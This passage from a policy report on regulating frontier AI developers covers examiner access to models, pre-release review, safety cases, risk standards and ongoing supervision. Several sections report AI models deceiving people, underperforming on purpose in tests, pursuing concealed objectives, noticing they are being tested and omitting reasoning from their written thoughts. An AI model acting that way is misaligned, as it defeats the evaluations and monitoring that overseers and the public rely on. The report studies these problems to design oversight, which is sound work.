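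Congress could find some of these problems early by requiring the regulator to publish each year its vacancies in each skill, how long staff stay, how many company tests they tried to reproduce, and how many they succeeded in reproducing. The regulator should also report how many people could do each essential job, because vacancy figures would not show, for example, that it relied on a single biologist.

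## Getting access to models, records and staff

Anyone can test a released model through an app, but even a well-staffed regulator also needs information that stays inside the company, such as how the model behaves without filters, which tests it failed and which versions employees are already using. Outside the EU, developers mostly decide who gets this information.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, helped establish the terms that later work uses. With black-box access, an examiner sends requests to a model and reads the answers. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal calculations, so the examiner can look for the causes of a behaviour or retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including its training data, code, documents and internal test results. Casper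 and colleagues argued that black-box tests can mislead, because a model may behave well on the questions an examiner thought to ask and badly on others. Such tests also give few clues about why a model fails.

Grey-box access, a partial view of a model's internals, falls between black-box and white-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators may need more than black-box access to answer high-stakes questions. A regulator needs finer distinctions than these three. The list below runs roughly from the access that companies grant most easily to the most sensitive, though an examiner can need one kind of access without needing those listed before it.

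| Access | What an examiner can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How it responds to users today, and whether its safeguards stop ordinary attempts at misuse | Whether a refusal conceals a dangerous skill |
| The model with safeguards off | What it could do for someone who got past them | How hard it is to get past them |
| Its written reasoning | Whether it misread a task, noticed that it was in a test or planned something it did not report | Any reasoning it did not write down |
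| Versions used only inside the company | What the newest models can do before the public has them | What employees have let those models do |
| Test results, training records and logs | Which tests the company ran and on which version, how it trained the model, and what the model did in use | Anything the company did not record |
| Interviews | Why people made a decision, and whether they followed procedure under pressure | What staff don't know or won't say |
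| The weights | Whether retraining brings out a concealed skill, and some of what happens inside the model as it answers | How the company behaved |

One experiment gives some idea of how much greater access to a model helps auditors. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only send requests to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and the fourth may have been unlucky, but the result fits what Casper and colleagues had predicted.

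In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from AISI and its research partners, one team built several models, some of which underperformed in tests on purpose. Another team tried to identify those models but found no reliable method. Retraining an underperforming model on a single correct example restored its full performance, but retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

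An examiner can do this kind of retraining without taking a copy of the weights if the developer runs the job on its own computers. A law should therefore distinguish between a right to use the weights and a right to possess them. A regulator could answer nearly all of its likely questions with only the right to use them.

### What evaluators receive today

According to Nguyen and colleagues, companies grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that outside evaluators typically get limited time, technical information and access to the model.

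A few organisations get more access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* names CAISI, AISI, METR and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described giving government testers models with some safeguards removed, prototypes of new safeguards and internal documents about how they worked. AISI also had access to OpenAI's models without their safeguards for its Zero Energy tests in 2026.

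Evaluators often test a different version from the one the public gets. In 2025, Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even to its own employees, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. It published Apollo's warning in the system card, the document describing the model and its tests. This was candid, but readers had to rely mainly on Anthropic's own tests for evidence that the released version was better.

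Outside evaluators usually have little time as well. Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In early tests, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real tendencies without a lot more work. Apollo gave no formal assessment.

Developers that give evaluators deeper access can also take more control over what they publish. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read some of the model's full reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition and said none of its other published reports had been subject to it. A company with that power could block an unwelcome finding without the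 public knowing it existed. It can also be hard to find out who did the testing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors will have to settle the same terms in their contracts, negotiating with the companies that hire them.

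### What the law lets examiners demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no American regulator has. Providers must keep technical documents on how they designed, trained and tested a model, and the Commission can demand these and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The articles that set out these powers don't mention interviews with staff.

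Providers that sign the EU's code of practice, as many large ones have, are also expected to give outside evaluators appropriate access. *Expanding External Access* points out that the code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice, and proposes a set of access levels to clarify it. Without such levels, a provider could claim that a week with the public product is appropriate access.

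In the United States, the three bills have moved on since November. Senator Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have turned their outline into a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare these two with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ over who would examine the models:

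| Law or bill | Who examines | What they can see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | Mainly once the provider offers the model in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Records, staff and systems, in the July text | Yearly for auditors; continuously for verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Enough to support a decision on approval | Before release |
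| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The models themselves, through direct testing | Before internal or external deployment |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives sets out examiners' rights in the most detail. Verifiers of very large developers would have timely access to the unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for their work. Developers could impose only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If a developer restricted access in any important way, the verifier would have to describe the restriction in its report, so that officials would know what the verifier had not seen.

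Auditors of smaller developers in the "large" tier would have weaker protection. A developer could make them read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The text doesn't require these limits to be narrow. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to back up a critical finding that the company disputes.

Government officials would get most of their information second-hand. They could demand a verifier's full report and supporting materials, and order another assessment to check the findings. But the July text's provisions on auditing and verification don't let them test a model themselves. The text is also unclear about which version of a compliance audit report the Under Secretary would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts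 for publication. Congress should specify the unredacted copy, since an official who sees only the public version can't judge whether the redactions are hiding a problem.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies so that they don't have to rely on second-hand information. They could test a model before employees began to rely on it and ask engineers in person about strange results. They would still depend on the company's staff for passes, accounts and answers, so the final bill would also need to list the records they could open and the people they could question. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, evaluators might not have their full powers until January 2029.

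Under a licensing rule like MONITOR's, the regulator can withhold approval until the developer produces the records. The regulator has less leverage over a model that the company intends to use only internally, because that model needs no approval for release.

### Where tests fall short

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions. If the model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test, as Apollo suspected Claude Opus 4.6 might, a good result may reveal little about ordinary use. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but the reasoning can be incomplete. Anthropic researchers gave models test questions with hints to the answers and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned using the hints (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 in about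 39%.

Those models are old now, but AISI reported in December 2026 that models were becoming harder to monitor. A regulator would therefore be unwise to base its whole system on reading models' reasoning.

This makes records more valuable. Logs of a model's ordinary work inside the company show what it did outside tests. METR used agents' records to reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in. Training records can show whether test questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the scores. They can also show whether the developer penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, which may teach a model to leave things out of that reasoning instead of behaving better.

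A complete list of test runs matters as much as the results. Suppose a model fails a safety test half the time, and the company runs the test five times but reports only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

The published result would probably look fine, and only the list of all five runs would reveal the problem. An examiner can check the list against the company's computing records. If the company claims 1,000 runs of 15 hours each, those records should show about 15,000 hours of use.

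ARI would require developers to keep internal records of automated research, with penalties for those that don't. The FRONTIER Act's July text is less consistent. It requires very large developers and their verifiers to keep each report and its supporting materials for at least five years. A developer in the "large" tier must keep its audit report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years, but the clause doesn't mention the evidence behind the report. Investigators might therefore have the auditor's conclusion after an accident but not the test logs.

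Examiners can use interviews to find out why records have gaps. If a company skipped a planned test, the log will show an empty week, but an engineer can say whether the equipment broke or a manager wanted to release on time. Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the examiner can speak to them without a manager in the room and the law protects them from retaliation.

### Did the company test what it released?

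Examiners should usually ask for the least access that answers their question, because they have to protect everything they collect. Suppose a company reports blocking 99% of 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, and the regulator wants to know whether the company tested its safeguards on the version it released.

An examiner can look for evidence in the public product by sending 300 new requests of the same kind from ordinary accounts, since the company might treat a known tester differently. If the safeguards work as reported, about three requests should get through, and the chance of 12 or more getting through is below one in 10,000. So if 12 get through, something has probably changed. If only three do, the company still may not have tested this version, because an untested version might do equally well.

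To answer the question, the examiner needs two records. One is the test log and the other is the log of what the company put on its public servers. Each should include a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them, and the version of the filters that ran alongside it:

| Record | Model fingerprint | Filter version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard test, 3 March | 7f3a | 12 |
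| Public release, 14 March | 7f3a | 13 |

The answer is no, because the company tested the right model with the wrong filters. It might have improved the filters in those 11 days, or loosened them because customers complained about refusals. The examiner would then ask for the record of the change and a new test.

The examiner can do this without a copy of the weights, the training data or access to the model's reasoning. To check the log, the examiner can watch an engineer calculate the fingerprint on a live server. Developers often compress a model so that it costs less to run, which changes the fingerprint but may barely change the model's behaviour. A mismatch is therefore not always a sign of wrongdoing. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the difficulty of detecting such changes among the obstacles for outside assessors. The simplest rule would require the company to repeat a sample of its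 safeguard tests after compression and record the result.

### Protecting what the regulator learns

Nguyen and colleagues expect a regulator to attract spies. Those spies would most want the model weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a regulator kept copies of the weights from six developers, spies could steal all six in a single break-in.

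The weights are safer if they stay with the developer and examiners work on its computers. However, the developer may then be able to see the examiners' tests and train its next model to pass them. *Expanding External Access* mentions privacy-preserving methods that can let an examiner test a model without either side seeing the other's material. It also suggests simpler precautions from other industries. The regulator could divide duties so that no one person sees everything, and the company could appoint a liaison to handle requests, which would reduce the strain on its engineers. The paper considers leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, though the evaluators it discusses mostly see much less than a regulator would.

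Companies also worry about their secrets reaching rivals, because an examiner who has read six developers' training methods knows things that any of them would pay for. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to incident and risk reports to officials who need the information, and would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal or state law officers who thought a developer had removed too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. ARI would also keep developers' filings on automated research confidential, apart from public summaries of the parts on safety, evaluation and human oversight, which are less commercially sensitive.

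Some findings would be too dangerous to share with the public or the company's ordinary staff. Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a regulator were the first to find such a weakness in cryptography, it would have to tell the people who could fix it while keeping it secret from people who could exploit it. Both the regulator and the developer would need secure offices and staff with security clearances. Otherwise, officials might know that a model was dangerous but be unable to tell its developer what to change.

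Experts from the US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Anthropic's model Claude for nuclear weapons risks. Because many details of these risks are classified, the experts then gave Anthropic an unclassified list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for suspicious conversations. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the filter caught about 95% of harmful questions in a preliminary test and raised no false alarms, though the test used artificial questions that the company had generated.

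## Reviewing a model before release

In a pre-release review, an outside body examines a finished model before the public can use it. Under a licensing rule, the developer also has to wait for approval. No American law requires either for frontier models, but in 2026 the Trump administration did something close to both.

### The informal vetting of 2026

On 2 June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no power to approve or block a launch, and one clause ruled out any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the public lost access to them. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created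 a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that they made the review voluntary in name only.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described officials approving access customer by customer, whereas OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The restrictions on Anthropic were also temporary, since it released a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public in November.

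In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). AISI still tested OpenAI's newest models in time to publish its Zero Energy results on 1 December.

The reported reason for these interventions was security, especially the risk of hacking, but the administration has not published the criteria it used. In August it finished a framework for the reviews that asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The big developers had read it by then, but open-source developers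 had mostly been left out (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A small company could therefore be held to a standard that only its larger rivals had seen.

The informal system was fast and let officials act on a new danger without waiting for Congress. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it mainly worries that nothing stops a President from using the same power to help a favoured company or political party. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at CAISSI, the government's testing centre, to report informally to one of its offices. This arrangement makes it harder to tell a technical finding from a political one.

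### Who has to prove what

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of three leading developers, Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, all published plans in the summer of 2026 that included independent testing before release. Amodei went furthest, calling for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release.

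The main schemes differ most in who has to make the case and what happens if nobody decides:

| Scheme | What the developer needs before release | Who has to make the case | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal US vetting | Nothing in law, but officials may ask it to wait | In practice, the developer | No published rule |
| Hassabis's plan | A review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first | The developer, once the review is compulsory | The developer can release while the review is voluntary |
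| MONITOR Act | Approval, with help from independent verifiers | The developer | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | To meet government safety standards | The developer on the standards, the Commerce Secretary on a block | The Secretary has to act to block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | A published report on the model | The government, if it wants to stop the model | Release does not depend on the verifier |
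| EU AI Act | To have assessed and reduced the risks | The Commission, if it wants to restrict the model | The provider needs no decision |

Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) that an older bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would also keep a model off the market until it met specified safety criteria. Senate negotiators were working on another version in September. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that this version would let the government block a release and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, but that the negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests.

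The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with AI. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The developer can release it if the government has to show that the model is probably dangerous, but not if the developer has to show that the chance is below 1%. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act lean towards putting the burden on developers. In the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

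### Notice and submission

A review starts when the developer notifies the regulator. If this happens when training begins, the regulator has months to assign staff and build tests, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. A developer that waits until a few weeks before release can tell the regulator much more, but leaves it little time to prepare. A law could require a short notice when training starts and a full submission when it ends.

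The submission should include the model, its safeguards, the complete test records and the developer's argument that the model is safe enough. The deadline should run from the day the regulator has all of this. Otherwise a company could hold back half the documents until just before the deadline. The US Food and Drug Administration handles this by taking up to 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review.

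Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the regulator could start reviewing an early version and keep the last week or two for repeating the most important tests on the final one.

Lawmakers also have to decide whether the review comes before public release or before employees rely on the model. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition of other groups asked Senate leaders for more examination at both points. The draft SAFE AI Act would require review before employees rely on the model. This would cover accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but it would also apply to models that never reach the public.

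### Tests and the safety case

The regulator or a verifier then repeats some of the developer's tests and runs others that the developer has not seen. Someone still has to explain why the results are enough to show that a release is safe. This explanation can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had mostly followed detailed rules written by officials, but now each had to identify the dangers on its own platform and explain how it controlled them. This approach suits frontier AI because developers know their models better than any official does and detailed rules would soon go out of date.

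In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen describe the main arguments that an AI developer could make. Applied to hacking, three of them would look like this:

| Argument | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | It fails every attempt to break into a test network | Better tools, or a model that underperforms on purpose |
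| Safeguards would stop it | Filters and account checks block nearly all harmful requests | A new way round the filters, or theft of the weights |
| The model wouldn't do it | It attacks nothing without permission in 1,000 simulations | Signs that it knew it was in a test |

The first argument is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models improve. After GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model was unable to break into an undefended network. OpenAI would have to rely on arguments about safeguards and the model's behaviour, for which the evidence is weaker.

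A safety case also becomes less certain with every claim it depends on. If it needs five independent claims to be true, and each is 95% likely, the whole argument holds with a probability of only

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by requiring developers to include the strongest evidence against their own case, and by assigning a team to look for anything the developers left out.

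### Questions and the deadline

The regulator will nearly always have questions. But if the developer can release its model when the regulator misses a deadline, as in OpenAI's June blueprint, a slow regulator's questions may have little effect.

When a regulator doesn't decide in time, the default can be to let the company proceed or to make it wait, and American regulators in other fields use both. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials have asked for more information or a court has stopped them. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its target date. A slow regulator therefore puts the public at risk under the first default and leaves companies with the cost of the delay under the second.

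An AI law could make models that cross a danger limit wait for a regulator's decision, as drugs do, and let other models be released after 30 days, as under merger rules. Some tests give results within days, so the regulator could sort models in the first week. It could extend the deadline once, with written reasons. Its questions should pause the deadline only until the company answers, or officials could delay a model indefinitely by asking more.

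The FRONTIER Act does not require a verifier to review a model before release. Its July text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a developer to publish its own report on a new model by the day of release, but the verifier's reports are on a separate schedule, due at least every six months. After each one, the developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, the verifier has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the results must reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. A model released just after one report could therefore be available for about seven months before this process ended.

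The verifier can act sooner. If it concludes that a new or changed model has invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it must report within seven days, and the developer's response must reach the Under Secretary within another 21. Sales can continue in the meantime unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the Act "a visibility bill at heart", which fits how the Act treats releases.

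### Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk

Every review needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is

anticipated benefits > probability of a catastrophe × size of the loss

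Imagine a model that will bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and could help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $13 million per life, close to the figure that US transport officials use, the loss would be $1.3 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the epidemic is below

$20 billion ÷ $1.3 trillion ≈ 1.5%

The imaginary model would pass with a 1% chance a year of killing 100,000 people, an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive is much stricter about industrial sites. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. The imaginary model's accident would be 50 times as likely as that limit and would kill 2,000 times as many people.

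Probably no one could estimate the benefits and the expected loss well enough to apply the test. A company's revenue gives some idea of the benefits, but many people use models for free, and some paid uses do harm. The probability of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because there have been no AI catastrophes to count. Suppose reasonable estimates of the benefits run from $5 billion to $50 billion a year, and estimates of the probability from one in 10,000 to one in 20. The expected loss then runs from $130 million to $65 billion, so an honest verifier could either pass or fail the model.

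The wording creates other problems. It counts all of a model's benefits, even if an older and safer model already provides most of them. If the older model supplied $18 billion of the $20 billion, counting only the $2 billion the new one adds would cut the acceptable risk to about 0.15% a year. The test also counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic harm, so it includes a model's help to honest businesses but ignores most of the fraud the model enables. And it allows a very popular model to pose more risk than an obscure one, even though an epidemic could kill people who have used neither.

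The test also doesn't by itself require a developer to make cheap improvements. Even if a $5 million filter would halve the danger, a developer whose model already passes could leave it out. British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard that would require the developer to install the filter. Congress could add a similar duty without requiring anyone to estimate a model's total benefits.

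Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks using clinical trials that measure both in the same patients, and the people who take the drug bear most of the risk. No such trial exists for an AI model that could help start an epidemic, and most of the risk would fall on people who don't use the model.

### Fixed capability limits

The alternative is a fixed limit, such as a rule requiring extra safeguards before the release of any model that breaks into a standard test network in at least half of its attempts. Companies can plan for a rule like this, the limit does not rise with a model's popularity, and no one has to put a price on a catastrophe.

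But somebody still has to choose the threshold, and small tests will give wrong results for some models whose true success rate is close to it. A model that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 16% chance of scoring below half in 12 attempts, but only about a 2% chance in 100. For hacking, this error is cheap to avoid, since 100 attempts would cost $16,800 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

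A fixed limit can also become obsolete. If defenders improve, a skill that was dangerous last year may no longer be. If a free open-weight model has the same skill, holding back a closed one does little good. The regulator would need the power to raise or lower its limits, and would need to publish its reasons.

The draft SAFE AI Act would have the government set binding standards, whereas Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require set levels of human oversight. That would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit applies to how AI is developed, so a developer could break it without having a dangerous model.

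For hacking, where testers can easily repeat a measurement, fixed limits combined with a duty to make reasonable improvements look better than the FRONTIER Act's test. Loss of control has no such measurement, so a regulator would have to rely more on the safety case and on cautious conditions. The regulator could still consider benefits when setting those conditions, for example by letting hospitals and software companies use a model before everyone else.

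### The two kinds of wrong decision

A reviewer can release a dangerous model or hold a safe one. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, of which 2 are dangerous, and the review catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly holds 10% of safe ones:

2 × 0.8 = 1.6 dangerous models caught, and 0.4 missed

38 × 0.1 = 3.8 safe models wrongly held

The review stops four-fifths of the danger, yet about 70% of the models it holds are safe. It also lets through a dangerous model every two and a half years on average. The results change a good deal with the error rates:

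| Review | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held | Share of held models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example (80% and 10%) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 30% |
| More lenient, same tests (50% and 2%) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 57% |
| Stricter, same tests (95% and 30%) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 14% |
| Better tests (95% and 5%) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 50% |

With the same tests, a regulator can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Compared with the example, the stricter review stops 0.3 more dangerous models a year and holds 7.6 more safe ones, or about 25 wrongful holds for each extra dangerous model stopped. The stricter review is worth it if releasing a dangerous model does more than 25 times as much damage as holding a safe one. That is surely true of a model that could help cause a pandemic, but it may not be true of one that could help with minor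 hacking.

Better tests reduce both errors. With them, the regulator catches as many dangerous models as it would under the stricter review, but holds 9.5 fewer safe ones a year. Companies that dislike delays therefore have a good reason to support spending on the regulator's testers.

The share of holds that are correct also depends on how many models are dangerous. If 10 of the 40 were dangerous, the review in the example would catch 8, miss 2 and wrongly hold 3, so nearly three-quarters of its holds would be correct. If dangerous models become more common, a regulator that seems overcautious today could look sensible in two years with the same tests.

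In practice, nobody knows these rates. If a regulator holds back a model, the public never finds out what would have happened, and a dangerous model may be on sale for months before anyone misuses it. The regulator could measure part of its performance by having another team secretly submit models altered to be dangerous. If reviewers caught 16 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. This would be much better than guessing, though real dangerous models might be harder to spot than planted ones.

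### Conditions and appeal

A regulator can often approve a model with conditions. It could approve the model for a few trusted organisations first, as happened with GPT-5.6, or require stronger filters, identity checks for some uses or regular reports on misuse. It could also make the approval expire after a year. Few of these conditions work for an open-weight model, because users can remove the filters. The regulator would therefore have to judge such a model as if it had no safeguards.

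A developer should be able to appeal a decision against it, but an ordinary court case can outlast a model's commercial life. One solution is for a small technical panel to rule within two weeks, after which the company could go to court if it still objects. A model that the regulator has found dangerous should stay off the market during the appeal, or developers could release it just by appealing. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure and access to the courts, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the restriction.

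Companies will appeal refusals, but nobody has a similar reason to appeal approvals, so a regulator that wanted to avoid court would approve too much. Congress could counter this by requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by letting a state attorney general challenge approvals.

### Why one approval is not enough

A review covers one version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. After release, the developer may retrain the model, let it use new software, give it more time to think or loosen a filter that annoyed customers. Suppose a product gets 50 updates a year, each with a 0.5% chance of opening a serious gap in its safety. The chance of at least one gap during the year is

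1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

The FRONTIER Act requires a new report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which includes releasing the weights or adding a feature if the change makes a new risk assessment necessary. This is a little circular, since someone has to think about the risk to know whether it needs assessing. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria, but large developers would describe in their own frameworks how they apply the criteria.

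Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates raised a model's success rate at breaking into networks by two percentage points, the rate could go from 10% to 50% without any single update looking substantial. The rule should compare each new version with the one the regulator approved, not with the previous version. Developers could get advance approval for small, routine updates, provided that they repeated certain tests and stayed within set limits. US law has allowed something similar for medical devices since 2022. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself, so the maker can carry them out without a new application.

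A model can become more dangerous even if its developer changes nothing. Someone may discover a new way round its filters, or build software that lets it work on a task for days instead of hours. An approval should therefore lapse or be reopened when new evidence contradicts the safety case.

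## Supervising developers day to day and investigating incidents

A regulator can reopen an approval only if it finds out that something has changed, and most changes happen inside the company between formal reviews. One way to find out is supervision, in which officials examine the company all year, can demand information whenever they need it, and have wide discretion over what to examine and how to respond. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from GovAI, argues that no other kind of regulation can both control the risks of frontier AI and keep its benefits.

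Supervision suits a fast-changing industry because supervisors can act without waiting for a new rule. Suppose a developer starts letting its models run experiments overnight with no staff present. A supervisor could ask the next morning who is alerted if something goes wrong, and press the company to keep someone on call. An agency might need a year to write a rule about such experiments, and by then the company might have changed how it runs them.

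The same discretion makes supervisors hard to hold to account. The GovAI paper accepts that supervisors can have real power with "limited accountability or oversight", and recommends supervision only where other approaches fail and the goal is important enough to justify that danger. Much of a supervisor's work is confidential, so the public can't see whether the supervisor was too lenient. A company that expects to deal with the same officials next year may give in to an unreasonable demand instead of going to court. Congress could require written reasons for formal demands, have an inspector general review a sample of closed cases, and make the regulator publish its findings after a delay.

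### A supervisory year

ARI would give each developer a standing team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks. With eight examiners, the low case in the budget above, and 1,600 working hours each, a team has 12,800 hours a year. It might divide them like this:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Scheduled examinations, one for each of ARI's five areas of risk | 5 × 1,200 = 6,000 |
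| Reading and checking four quarterly filings | 4 × 250 = 1,000 |
| Regular meetings, reading logs and following up old findings | 2,800 |
| Reserve for examinations that nobody planned | 3,000 |

In a scheduled examination, the team picks a subject, such as how employees use unreleased models. It requests records, checks a sample of the company's claims against them, interviews staff and gives the company a deadline for fixing any problems. A for-cause examination starts with a specific worry, and ARI would let either an incident report or a whistleblower trigger one.

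The quarterly filings cover automated AI research. ARI modeled them on the reports that American companies file with the SEC every quarter and within days of certain major events. A developer would file its figures on computing power and human review each quarter. It would report any material change within four business days of discovering it, along with any precautions in its safety framework that the change had triggered. A developer could correct an honest mistake without penalty and would not be punished solely for making a truthful disclosure.

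Quarterly filings can show gradual changes that don't trigger urgent reports, but they arrive later. Suppose the regulator defined a material change as a jump of ten percentage points in the share of research computing that runs without human direction. A company whose share rose by four points every month would never have to file an urgent report, though its share would go from 20% to 68% in a year. The quarterly figures would show the rise. However, large companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file with the SEC, and on that schedule a supervisor might not learn of an event in early April until 9 August.

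Employees can report dangers much faster, but California's SB 53 protects only some of those who do. CalMatters (2025) describes the protected group as employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who runs servers might be the first to notice an AI agent somewhere it shouldn't be, yet fall outside the protected group.

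To be protected, employees must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer broke the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. Few engineers could judge whether a strange log entry meets that test. A federal law could protect anyone at the company, including contractors, who reports a safety concern to the regulator in good faith. Most of those reports would probably be minor, which is one reason to keep hours in reserve.

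### Evidence from workplaces and banks

Nobody has tested supervision on AI developers, but researchers have measured the effects of inspections in other industries. California's workplace safety agency used to randomly choose some companies in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compares 409 workplaces that the agency inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

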